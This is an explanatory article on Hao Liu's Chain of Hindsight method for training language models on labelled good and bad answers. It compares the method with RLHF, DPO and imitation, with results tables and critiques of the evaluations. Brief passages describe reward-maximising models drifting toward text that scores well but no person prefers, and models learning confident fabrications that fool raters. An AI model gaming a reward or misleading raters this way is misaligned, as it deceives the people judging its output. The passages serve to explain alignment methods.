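# Hao Liu's Chain of Hindsight and learning from feedback beyond RLHF

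## Hao Liu's route from reinforcement learning to language models

Hao Liu is a machine learning researcher who did his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robot learning. His main contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, is Chain of Hindsight (CoH), a method for training a language model on good and bad answers together. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns human judgements of a model's answers into a numerical score and trains the model to earn a high one. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) argued that a model can learn directly from the labelled answers, without the score. Other researchers have proposed different ways to use human judgements.

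Liu came to language models from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *Hao Liu 0055*, one of a hundred for researchers with that name. Its three conference papers from 2021 are all about agents that learn before they have a task. The 2022 list includes both work on robot control and a first paper on training language models. Chain of Hindsight followed in February 2023. Abbeel is a co-author of everything on the list except one 2022 paper, which Liu wrote with researchers at DeepMind. Liu spent two years part-time at DeepMind and Google Brain, according to UC San Diego's notice for his March 2024 talk, *Towards a Machine Capable of Learning Everything*.

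He also worked on two openly available language models, Koala and OpenLLaMA. From May 2023 his papers turn to context length, the number of tokens (pieces of text, image or video) that a model can process at once. *RingAttention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2024) describes a way to spread one long sequence over many chips. *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with contexts of a million tokens.

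### Exploring before there is a task

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, such as the score in a video game, and the agent starts from nothing on each new game. In early papers, Liu tried to move most of the learning to an earlier phase, in which the agent explores without a score before it is given a task. The difficulty is choosing what to reward during that phase.

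Liu and Abbeel's answer in *Behavior From the Void* (2021) was novelty, in a method they called APT (active pre-training). A neural network compresses each image the agent sees into a short list of numbers, z. The method then looks up the k most similar states in the agent's past experience, z₁ to zₖ, and pays a reward that grows with their distance. Leaving aside the exact choice of distance, the formula is:

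r = log(1 + (1/k) · Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖)

The agent gets more reward the farther a state is from its nearest neighbours among earlier states, so it spreads its visits as widely as it can. Using these distances avoids having to estimate how probable each image is, a difficult step that earlier approaches often required. The distances have to be measured in the compressed representation because two pictures can differ in most of their pixels and still show the same situation. After a long phase without game scores, Liu and Abbeel added the scores as rewards, and APT reached human-level performance on 12 Atari games. In the notice for Liu's 2024 talk, UC San Diego describes this line of work as letting pretrained models "outperform human experts in gameplay", which is fair for some games but not for Atari as a whole.

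APT leaves the agent with a habit of wandering and no record of which parts of the wandering would suit which task. Liu and Abbeel's next paper, *APS: Active Pretraining with Successor Features* (2021), dealt with this by adding a device from older reinforcement learning research. Suppose that a list of features φ describes each state and that a task is a list of weights w, so that the reward in a state is φ · w. The successor features ψ of an action are the features the agent can expect to meet from then on, with later ones counting for less. The value of the action is then simply:

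Q = ψ · w

APS represents the consequences of the agent's actions (ψ) separately from its current goal (w). During pretraining, APS draws w at random in place of a real task and rewards the agent both for novelty and for behaviour that fits the current w. For a real task, it uses regression to find the w that best explains a few observed rewards, and the agent starts from the behaviour it has already learned for that w. On Atari 100k, which allows only about two hours of play with the score visible, APS beat earlier methods that combined reward-free pretraining with training on the task.

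Later that year, Laskin, Yarats, Liu and colleagues (2021) built *URLB*, a benchmark of twelve control tasks for simulated bodies. It allowed a fairer comparison of eight exploration methods, including APT and APS, because they all ran on shared code. All eight made some progress, but none solved the benchmark. Methods that try to learn a set of distinct skills, such as APS, tended to do worse than simpler ones, so the refinement that had helped on Atari did not clearly help with controlling a simulated body.

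### Base models, preferences and RLHF

Language models are trained in a similar sequence, with a long phase of general learning and a shorter one that adapts the model to a purpose. In *Lecture 8*, from a Berkeley course on unsupervised learning, Liu (2024) divided the process into pretraining, finetuning and "learning from feedback", meaning improving a model with feedback on its own outputs. His examples of feedback were human judgements and error messages from faulty code.

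Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, maximising Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Any text can serve as training material, since the next token is always there to check the prediction against. But a base model continues text, and the likely continuation of a question may be another question rather than a helpful answer.

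Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. People write or select good answers, and the model is trained further to reproduce them, with the same objective as before. But good answers take time and money to produce, and a model trained only on good ones gets no direct information about what makes an answer bad. Comparing answers is usually easier than writing them. For example, a labeller who would struggle to write a good summary of a long post can often tell which of two summaries is better. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person has marked as better.

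RLHF is a way of using such pairs. The version that became standard for language models is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and Liu taught it from their paper. It begins with SFT on human demonstrations. Then comes the reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. Nobody tells this network what the scores should be. It learns them from the preference pairs, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

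P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the labellers' choices.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here the designers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is, on average:

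r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the SFT step, and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs. An answer that the new model gives far more readily than the old one did has to earn a correspondingly higher score. The reason for the penalty is that the reward model is only an estimate, and a poor one for answers unlike those that the labellers compared. Without it, the language model can drift towards strange text that scores well and that no person would prefer.

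The algorithm for this step is normally proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO compares each answer's score with a predicted score, makes better-than-predicted answers more probable and worse ones less so, and limits how much a single update can change the model. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and only the separate drift penalty keeps the model near its starting point. A typical PPO set-up runs four networks: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model, and one that predicts scores. Liu and colleagues object that this method is challenging to optimise and depends on a reward function that may itself be wrong.

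### Two older ideas about failed attempts

The alternative drew on two ideas from reinforcement learning. Abbeel had a hand in both.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues proposed the older method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). If a robot arm has to push a puck to a target and the puck stops somewhere else, the attempt earns no reward, and an agent that fails every time learns nothing. But the same movements would have succeeded if the target had been where the puck stopped. So the method stores the attempt a second time with the goal changed to match the outcome, and the agent learns how to reach that place. In one experiment, the agent had to turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time, with no sign of progress until the strings matched. Relabelling the attempts raised the longest strings a standard algorithm could handle from 13 digits to 50.

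A program can check whether the puck reached its goal by measuring a distance. Prose has no comparable measure, and it is seldom obvious what request a poor summary would have satisfied. Liu and colleagues kept the principle that a model can learn from a failure once it is accurately described, and they used human ratings, put into words, as the description.

The other idea came from the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which learns from trajectories. A trajectory is one recorded run of an agent through a task, and its return is the total reward collected. Chen and colleagues wrote each trajectory as a sequence, much like a sentence, that repeats the reward still to come, the state and the action taken. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict the actions. Bad runs are as usable as good ones because each is labelled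 with the reward it earned. After training, the user asks for good behaviour by requesting a high return. If the user requests a return of 10 and the first action earns 3, the model predicts the next action given a remaining return of 7. On Atari games and simulated locomotion, this did as well as or better than leading methods for learning from recorded data, without any step that maximises reward.

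A recorded return may be high because the agent played well or because it was lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that conditioning on returns can mislead an agent when chance plays a large part. This problem seems less serious for language, where a rater judges the answer itself, though raters can also be swayed by features that don't make an answer better.

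Conditional SFT applies the Decision Transformer's trick to language. The model trains on single answers, each preceded by a label such as "Good" or "Bad", and is prompted with "Good" when used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Chain of Hindsight resembles this method, but present it as a step further because their model trains on several labelled answers in one sequence.

### What Liu has said about alignment

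Liu's clearest public statement on alignment is in the opening lines of the Chain of Hindsight paper. For language models to have a positive effect on society, he and his colleagues write, "it is of paramount importance for them to be aligned with human values". They call human feedback one of the most critical elements for this and expect it to expose problems of accuracy, fairness and bias. They use alignment in a practical sense, close to making a model give the answers people prefer, which is what the paper's experiments measure. In the paper, the lecture and the notice for the 2024 talk, Liu takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it.

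Liu's case against reinforcement learning does not seem to have been a matter of principle. On GitHub he describes the Chain of Hindsight code as "A Scalable RLHF Method", using the term loosely for any training on human feedback, since the paper's method is meant to avoid reinforcement learning. Three months after posting that paper, he co-authored *DPOK* (2023), in which Fan, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned image generators with reinforcement learning and a learned reward. In his 2024 lecture, Liu told students that RLHF "outperforms SFT and scales well to larger model size", citing the OpenAI results. The text of his 138 slides does not mention Chain of Hindsight. His closing list of open problems covers models that predict the world in text, images and actions, reasoning that stays consistent over many steps, and efficiency.

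## Chain of Hindsight: training on good and bad answers together

Liu and colleagues wanted a method as simple as SFT that could also learn from bad answers. They argue that training only on good answers may leave a model poor at spotting and correcting errors, and so less able to handle new kinds of requests. RLHF uses bad answers too, but the language model itself receives only a score.

Their hypothesis was that a model can learn from reading a bad answer if the text also includes a judgment of that answer and a better one for comparison. People learn well from such comparisons. Language models have a related ability, called in-context learning, to pick up a pattern from examples earlier in the same text, and CoH is meant to use that ability during training.

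### From a preference pair to a training sequence

Suppose that a model has given two answers to a question about neural networks, and that a labeller prefers the second. CoH joins everything into one piece of text:

How to explain neural networks to a child? Bad: Neural networks are used in … Good: A neural network is like a robot brain …

During training, the model predicts the good answer from the question, the bad answer and both labels, so it can learn how answers labeled good tend to differ from those labeled bad. In use, the model receives the user's question with the label "Good" and writes an answer, without having to write a bad one first.

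The three datasets in the experiments consist of pairs of answers, and every template that Liu and colleagues list takes two, though a chain could in principle hold many.

The templates are stock phrases that label the answers in different ways. One puts "a bad summary is" before the first answer and "a better summary is" before the second. Another, for dialogue, contrasts "you are a helpful assistant" with "you are an unhelpful assistant". For each pair, the training program picks a template at random and fills in the two answers. Liu and colleagues call this natural language feedback, but the name overstates it because no labeller commented on any particular answer. A template can label a summary as worse but can't identify a specific flaw, such as leaving out the main point. They mention open-ended comments from people as a possibility but did not try them.

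Half of the 24 templates in the paper's appendix begin with the favourable label, so the order of good and bad varies. Three are printed with their labels reversed, putting the preferred answer after "bad", "you are an unhelpful assistant" and "you are a disrespectful and biased assistant". This could be a typing error in the list. If the training code contained the same error, the model was trained on some sequences that reversed the labellers' judgements.

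### What the model learns to predict

The loss covers only the answers. Liu and colleagues found that training the model to predict the labels as well gets in the way when it later has to write. If mᵢ is 1 for a token that belongs to an answer and 0 for any other token, the quantity to maximise is:

Σ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

This is the pretraining objective with some of the tokens left out of the sum. The paper's formula puts the mask inside the logarithm, as a factor in a product of probabilities. With the mask there, a single label would make the product zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so Liu and colleagues must have meant the sum above.

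The paper is less clear about which answers count toward the loss. In one passage the model has to predict every token outside the feedback, while another passage averages the loss over the last answer only. The difference matters because people later use the model to write after "Good" with no other answer in view. If the loss covers every answer, the sequences that open with a good answer train the model for exactly that. If it covers only the last answer, the model is only ever trained to write with another answer in front of it.

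Two answers to the same prompt can be nearly identical, especially in Anthropic's dialogue data. A model could then predict much of the second answer by copying the first, and learn little about quality. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0 to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens during training. Liu had tried this kind of masking on ordinary language modelling in 2022.

They also mix in general text from the Pile, a large open collection, so that the model keeps its other abilities. Writing t for a token of general text, the full objective is:

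Σ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + 1.5 · Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

OpenAI's version of RLHF included a similar term, and Liu and colleagues added it to every method they compared.

CoH needs one network, compared with four in a typical PPO set-up. Its training sequences are longer, however, and Liu and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation. CoH learns only from answers that someone has already collected and rated, whereas PPO keeps producing new answers and scoring them as the model changes. Liu and colleagues leave training on fresh comparisons to future work. They describe CoH as part of the SFT family and "complementary to RLHF", so a developer could use both.

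### Results against the other methods

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and models from Meta's OPT family. They pooled three sets of human judgements: 19,578 comparisons of answers to questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

The baselines for CoH were the untuned base model, SFT, conditional SFT, RLHF with PPO, and SFT with an unlikelihood loss. The last method trains on good answers as usual and also lowers the probability of each token in a bad answer, by maximising log(1 − p) for those tokens instead of log p.

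In the main test, 75 human labellers hired through an outside platform compared two outputs at a time and could declare a tie. They judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post's important points, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table averages over these criteria, and all figures are percentages of comparisons.

| CoH against | Summaries: CoH won | Tied | CoH lost | Dialogue: CoH won | Tied | CoH lost |
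|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.5 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 15.2 |
| SFT | 44.0 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 19.1 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 17.0 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF (PPO) | 45.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 23.4 |

CoH won more often than it lost in every evaluation. Against RLHF, it won 45.3 per cent of the summary comparisons and lost 30.8 per cent, and on dialogue it won 36.9 per cent and lost 23.4 per cent. Excluding ties, it won about six in ten comparisons on both tasks.

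CoH's lead over RLHF on summaries was 20 points for coverage and only 7 for accuracy. Length may partly explain this, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but Liu and colleagues do not report the summaries' lengths. They print four examples beside summaries from the base model, and the CoH summary is longer in three. In one of those three, the poster is newly single after a relationship that began at 16 and asks how to start dating again. The base model wrote a single sentence about a person struggling after a break-up, while the CoH summary included the poster's main point, the request for advice.

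The RLHF results are surprisingly weak. On summaries, CoH led plain SFT by 15.8 points and RLHF by 14.5, which suggests that PPO added very little to SFT. That is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI results that Liu later taught his students, in which RLHF clearly beat SFT. Liu and colleagues report tuning PPO and the reward model for the best results, but PPO is hard to tune, and a weak baseline would exaggerate CoH's advantage. RLHF did better on dialogue, where CoH led SFT by 20.3 points and RLHF by 13.5. The paper does not compare CoH with direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, even in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024.

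Comparing CoH with conditional SFT is a better test of the central idea, because both methods learn from bad answers and their labels, and the main difference is that conditional SFT trains on one answer at a time. CoH beat it by 12.7 points on summaries and 14.7 on dialogue. If those margins are reliable, training on the answers side by side helps.

On both tasks, CoH beat unlikelihood training by more than it beat the base model, which suggests that unlikelihood training was worse than no fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra loss damages the model's ability to write. This is plausible because most of the words in a bad answer are ordinary ones that a good answer also needs, and the loss makes all of them less likely.

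CoH also scored highest on two automatic measures, with RLHF second on both. The first was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. Conditional SFT was close behind RLHF on this measure. The second tested whether a model could pick out the preferred dialogue in a pair from the HH data.

### Weak points in the human comparisons

Liu and colleagues considered live conversations between labellers and models too costly, so they took preferred conversations from the HH data, kept the human side and replaced each assistant reply with one from the model under test. From the second human message on, the person is therefore responding to what a different model wrote. Labellers could still judge which replies read better, but not how a model copes with a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies, including its mistakes.

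The instructions also defined helpfulness in an unusual way, first as active listening, open-mindedness, empathy and respect, and then as whether the dialogue led to a tangible result. A warm tone may therefore have strongly influenced labellers' judgments. Chain of Hindsight led RLHF by 7.6 points on helpfulness, compared with 19.4 on harmlessness.

Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, and the tables do not include the number of comparisons behind each percentage. Seventy-five people could have made a few hundred judgements or many thousands. The large margins over the base model are probably real either way, but a 7-point lead might be due to chance if the sample was small.

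The version of the paper that Liu and colleagues posted in February 2023 had 15 labellers and a masking rate of 15 per cent. The final version has 75 labellers, a masking rate of 0 to 5 per cent and a different loss. Several rows of results are identical in the two versions, so it is unclear which set-up those rows describe.

### Wording, model size and second attempts

To find out how much the stock phrases contribute, Liu and colleagues trained a version of CoH with bare labels instead. When the two versions were compared on summaries, the one with fuller phrases won 15.1 per cent of the time, lost 10.6 per cent and tied 74.3 per cent. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 14.1 and 11.6 for wins and losses.) The version with bare labels still beat RLHF, by 42.4 to 32.1 per cent. The phrasing therefore seems to matter little, at least when it comes from templates. Real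 comments from labellers might matter more, since they would carry information that a label does not.

Model size made a bigger difference. On the summarisation benchmark, the smaller CoH models did slightly worse than the SFT baselines, and CoH overtook SFT and RLHF only as the models grew. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method scales well. It also fits their hypothesis, since larger models are generally better at in-context learning and so can gain more from a comparison within the text. On this evidence, plain SFT looks like the safer choice for small models.

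Another experiment tested whether a model could improve on its own work. Liu and colleagues asked for a summary, then a "good and accurate" one, then a "better and more accurate" one, keeping the earlier attempts in context. The RLHF model's first summary scored well on ROUGE, but its second and third were no better. The CoH model's scores rose with each request. Liu and colleagues infer that the RLHF model cannot understand what people intend, but that inference is too strong. CoH trains on sequences in which a better answer follows a worse one, so the experiment closely matches its training. PPO trains a model to give one good answer, not to improve on an earlier attempt. The result shows a useful ability in CoH, but a fair comparison would need an RLHF model that had also been trained to revise.

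### Did CoH avoid an "alignment tax"?

Fine-tuning a model on human preferences can make it worse at other tasks, a loss called an alignment tax. Liu and colleagues tested for this by running GPT-J on 22 standard language tests with and without fine-tuning. They report that average performance fell after SFT and rose moderately after CoH, and conclude that CoH is less prone to this tax.

The differences are tiny. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average score was 40.60 for the base model, 40.54 for SFT and 40.95 for CoH. SFT matched the base model at 42.53 with one example and scored slightly higher than it with several. SFT caused hardly any drop in performance for CoH to avoid, possibly because every method trained partly on general text.

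Most of CoH's gain in the first comparison comes from one test, WSC, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to and the score rose from 36.5 to 42.8. Without WSC, the average gain over the base model falls from 0.35 points to about 0.07 on the other 21 tests. The base model's scores also come from GPT-J's original developers, while Liu and colleagues measured the other two models themselves, and small differences in procedure could easily produce gaps of this size. The results do support the more modest claim that CoH did no visible harm to the model's general ability.

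### Two close relatives from 2023

Around the same time, *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, by Zhang, Fangchen Liu and colleagues, proposed a similar method called Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR). Abbeel co-authored both this paper and CoH's. HIR changes the instruction to suit the answer, which makes it closer than CoH to hindsight experience replay, the robotics method that treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. If a model gets a sum wrong, for example, HIR can change the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, so that the model's answer follows it. The model then trains on the relabeled instructions and their answers, without a reward model.

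Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large benchmark for language models. It beat their baselines and did about as well as, or better than, supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning problems suit this approach because a program can often check the answer and relabel the instruction without human judgement.

Liu and colleagues describe HIR as a special case of CoH with a chain of length one. They also point out that HIR combines three losses, whereas CoH has a single objective of the kind used in pretraining. HIR does show the model one answer at a time, but their description leaves out that HIR rewrites the request, while CoH keeps the request and adds a verdict.

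The other related method, described in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues, applies the labels earlier. The paper was published in the same month as the first version of CoH. During pretraining, the model learns from text marked according to human preferences, so it doesn't have to learn from unmarked bad text first and then unlearn the habit. Liu and colleagues report that this improved alignment with human preferences, and again describe the method as similar to a chain of length one. It costs a developer much more than CoH because it requires training a model from the start, while CoH can begin with any existing base model.

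Liu and colleagues did not compare CoH directly with either method, so their evidence that a chain of two answers is better than one comes from the comparison with conditional SFT.

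## The rival views: rewards, direct preference training and imitation

### Maximising a reward

A model that has learned which answers people call good, and is then asked for a good one, still tends to give answers like those it gave before. Reward maximisation can move it much further from those answers.

Suppose that a model has three possible answers to a question. It usually gives answer A, which raters seldom like, and rarely gives answer C, which they nearly always like. Conditioning on "Good" multiplies each answer's starting probability by its chance of a good rating, then rescales the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, that comes to 0.12 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.09 for C. The RLHF objective, with the chance of a good rating as the reward, has a different solution:

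π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When the penalty weight β is 0.1, the exponential multiplies A's probability by about 7, B's by about 150 and C's by about 8,100, before rescaling.

| Answer | Starting probability | Chance of a good rating | After conditioning on "Good" | After maximising the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
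| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The starting model earns a good rating 36 per cent of the time, the conditioned model 50 per cent and the reward maximiser 88 per cent. The best argument for RLHF is that, if the reward is right, maximising it produces much better outputs than conditioning does.

The two methods are more closely related than they appear in the table. Luo, Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, show that conditioning solves a reward problem where the reward is the logarithm of the chance of a good rating and β is 1. Conditioning therefore amounts to a gentle form of reward maximisation with a fixed strength, while in RLHF the developer chooses the strength by setting β.

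Optimising harder for the ratings does more damage when the ratings are wrong. Suppose C is a confident fabrication that fools the raters, but a careful expert would call it good only 10 per cent of the time. The expert would then call the starting model's answers good 28 per cent of the time, the conditioned model's 30 per cent and the reward maximiser's 12 per cent. A larger β would limit the harm, but it would also reduce the gain when the ratings are right.

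The example simplifies CoH by treating it as training on one answer with one label, which is conditional SFT. CoH shows the model two answers together, and "Good" means better than the other one. There is no equally simple formula for what the model learns from such pairs. The example also assumes that both methods reach their ideal solution, which PPO often doesn't.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that an agent like the Decision Transformer does nearly as well as possible if its data include returns as high as the one requested, if chance plays almost no part in the task, and if the user requests the right return.

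In one of their counterexamples, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. An agent asked for a return of 1 will always choose the second, because only that action has ever given 1. Asking for 0.9 solves that problem, but in another of their examples no request helps. A good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent, but the agent that produced the training data chose the good action only a tenth of the time. The two actions therefore account for equal shares of the successes (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a new agent conditioned on success picks the bad action half the time. A base model that seldom gives its best answer has much the same problem.

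Return-conditioned agents also can't, in general, join the good start of one recorded run to the good ending of another, unlike methods that estimate the value of each step. Those methods did better on most of the benchmark datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, though the Decision Transformer did best on a small but good dataset of 25 human demonstrations. Joining runs hardly matters for a short reply with one rating, but it probably matters more for a long proof or program, where a bad answer can contain a good first half.

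A developer could also combine the two methods, using CoH to get a better starting model and then training it further with reinforcement learning, which Liu himself used in *DPOK* (2023).

### Training directly on preference pairs

DPO aims for the same solution as RLHF without a reward model or a reinforcement learning step. The idea of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, was to turn the formula for the ideal model around. Given any model π, the reward for which that model would be ideal is:

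r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

In RLHF's account of preferences, a person's choice depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The rest can go straight into the formula that RLHF uses to fit its reward model. Writing y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies DPO to step-by-step reasoning, gives the loss as:

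−log σ( β · log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − β · log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) )

Here σ is the same curve that RLHF uses to turn a difference in scores into a chance of winning. The language model serves as its own reward model. The more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher the answer's implied reward. With β at 0.1, the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins reaches 73 per cent only when training has raised its probability relative to the rejected answer's by a factor of about 22,000. Over an answer of 100 tokens, that is a relative gain of only about 10 per cent per token.

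CoH includes the rejected answer in the training text, labelled "Bad", for the model to learn from, while DPO makes that answer less likely relative to the preferred one. Unlikelihood training also pushes bad answers down, and it did very badly in Liu and colleagues' tests. But DPO's push fades once the gap between the two answers is wide enough, whereas the unlikelihood loss keeps pushing down any word in a bad answer that is still probable. Unlike CoH, DPO has no label that the user can change later to get a different kind of answer.

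Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on Reddit summaries, starting both from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the answers that people had preferred in the dataset. Liu and colleagues had also used GPT-J and both kinds of data, so a comparison with DPO would have been natural, but their paper doesn't include one.

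PPO did better than DPO in a later test, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares the two on the same base models and data. PPO led by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but tended to lose about 2.5 on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a maths problem step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the two methods perform equally well when the reward model and the language model can express equivalent sets of preferences. Any gap must then come from a mismatch between the models, too little data or imperfect training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points to some practical causes. DPO tends to overfit its fixed set of pairs, so it performs worse with noisy labels and on prompts unlike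 those in training. It also penalizes a whole answer for one mistake in a long chain of reasoning. CoH also learns from fixed pairs with one judgment per answer, so it may well share these weaknesses.

### An independent test of Chain of Hindsight

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared CoH with DPO in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on the HH data with several methods, including their own, PRO, which trains on a ranking of any number of answers. They then scored the results with a reward model not used in training. The untuned model scored 38.9. They also ran the test with a third answer, from either ChatGPT or the small open model Alpaca, added to each pair of answers.

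| Method | Original pairs | With an Alpaca answer | With a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoH | 45.0 | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| SFT on the top-ranked answer | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| RLHF | 48.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

CoH came last each time, behind even SFT, and trailed DPO by 8 to 12 points. On the original pairs, it fell short of SFT mostly in harmlessness, scoring 45.5, below the untuned model's 51.2. On the three sets of helpfulness prompts, it was within 2.4 points of SFT. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, by contrast, CoH beat RLHF most clearly on harmlessness.

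CoH had the highest BLEU score on the original pairs, 24.1 against 21.8 for SFT. Like ROUGE, BLEU measures overlap with a reference text. CoH therefore seems to have learned the wording of the data better than the preferences in it.

Song and colleagues were promoting their own method, PRO, and the scores come from a reward model, which may give higher scores to methods that resemble its own training, as DPO and PRO do. Their human annotators compared only PRO's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, and found them about equal. Even so, the test is good reason to doubt that CoH generally beats SFT and RLHF, and it doesn't support choosing CoH over DPO.

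### Imitating a stronger model

Imitation is cheaper still. If a stronger model already gives good answers, a developer can fine-tune on them without paying anyone to write or rate answers. Koala, the chatbot Liu helped build at Berkeley, learned largely from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Liu and colleagues report that CoH performs about as well as Koala, which is impressive because CoH doesn't need a stronger model to copy.

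Liu also co-wrote *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which casts doubt on the value of such parity. The team fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly shared ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the imitation answers as equal or better.

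On standard tests of knowledge, coding and factual recall, broad imitation brought no improvement, and sometimes a loss. One of these tests, Natural Questions, asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia:

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation on similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation worked well with only about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers, but it improved one skill rather than the whole model.

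The raters had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used one 13 per cent of the time, while the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81 per cent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example, the imitation model explains a reinforcement learning technique with the same structure as ChatGPT, an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation is completely wrong, while ChatGPT's is mostly right.

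Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Training it to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. They recommend that open-source developers work on better base models, because larger ones did much better on the benchmarks. They still think imitation is useful when the base model is strong, because it saves the cost of labelling. The imitation models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text than the base models did.

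The same weakness affects any method that learns from raters. If raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, CoH, RLHF and DPO will all teach a model to sound confident. This also limits how far one can trust Liu and colleagues' main evidence for CoH, since it consists of rater preferences. The ratings of summaries are probably more reliable than the rest, because a rater can check a summary against the original post.

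Liu also worked on base models. He and Xinyang Geng made OpenLLaMA, an openly licensed reproduction of Meta's LLaMA in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the first version on a trillion tokens from RedPajama, a public dataset, and reported results comparable to the original LLaMA's on most tests.

They also released snapshots from different stages of pretraining, which let other researchers study how abilities develop. Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, fine-tuned such snapshots on school maths problems and a test of general knowledge. The ability to do these tasks appeared in weaker snapshots with fine-tuning than with a few worked examples in the prompt, and in still weaker ones with more fine-tuning data. Snell, who also co-authored the imitation paper, still concludes that broad improvement requires more pretraining.

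### Learning from written feedback

CoH's stock phrases give little more than a verdict, and Liu and colleagues left the use of real comments to later work. Luo and colleagues took up that idea in September 2025, arguing that a single score loses too much information. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both score 0.8, though they call for different corrections.

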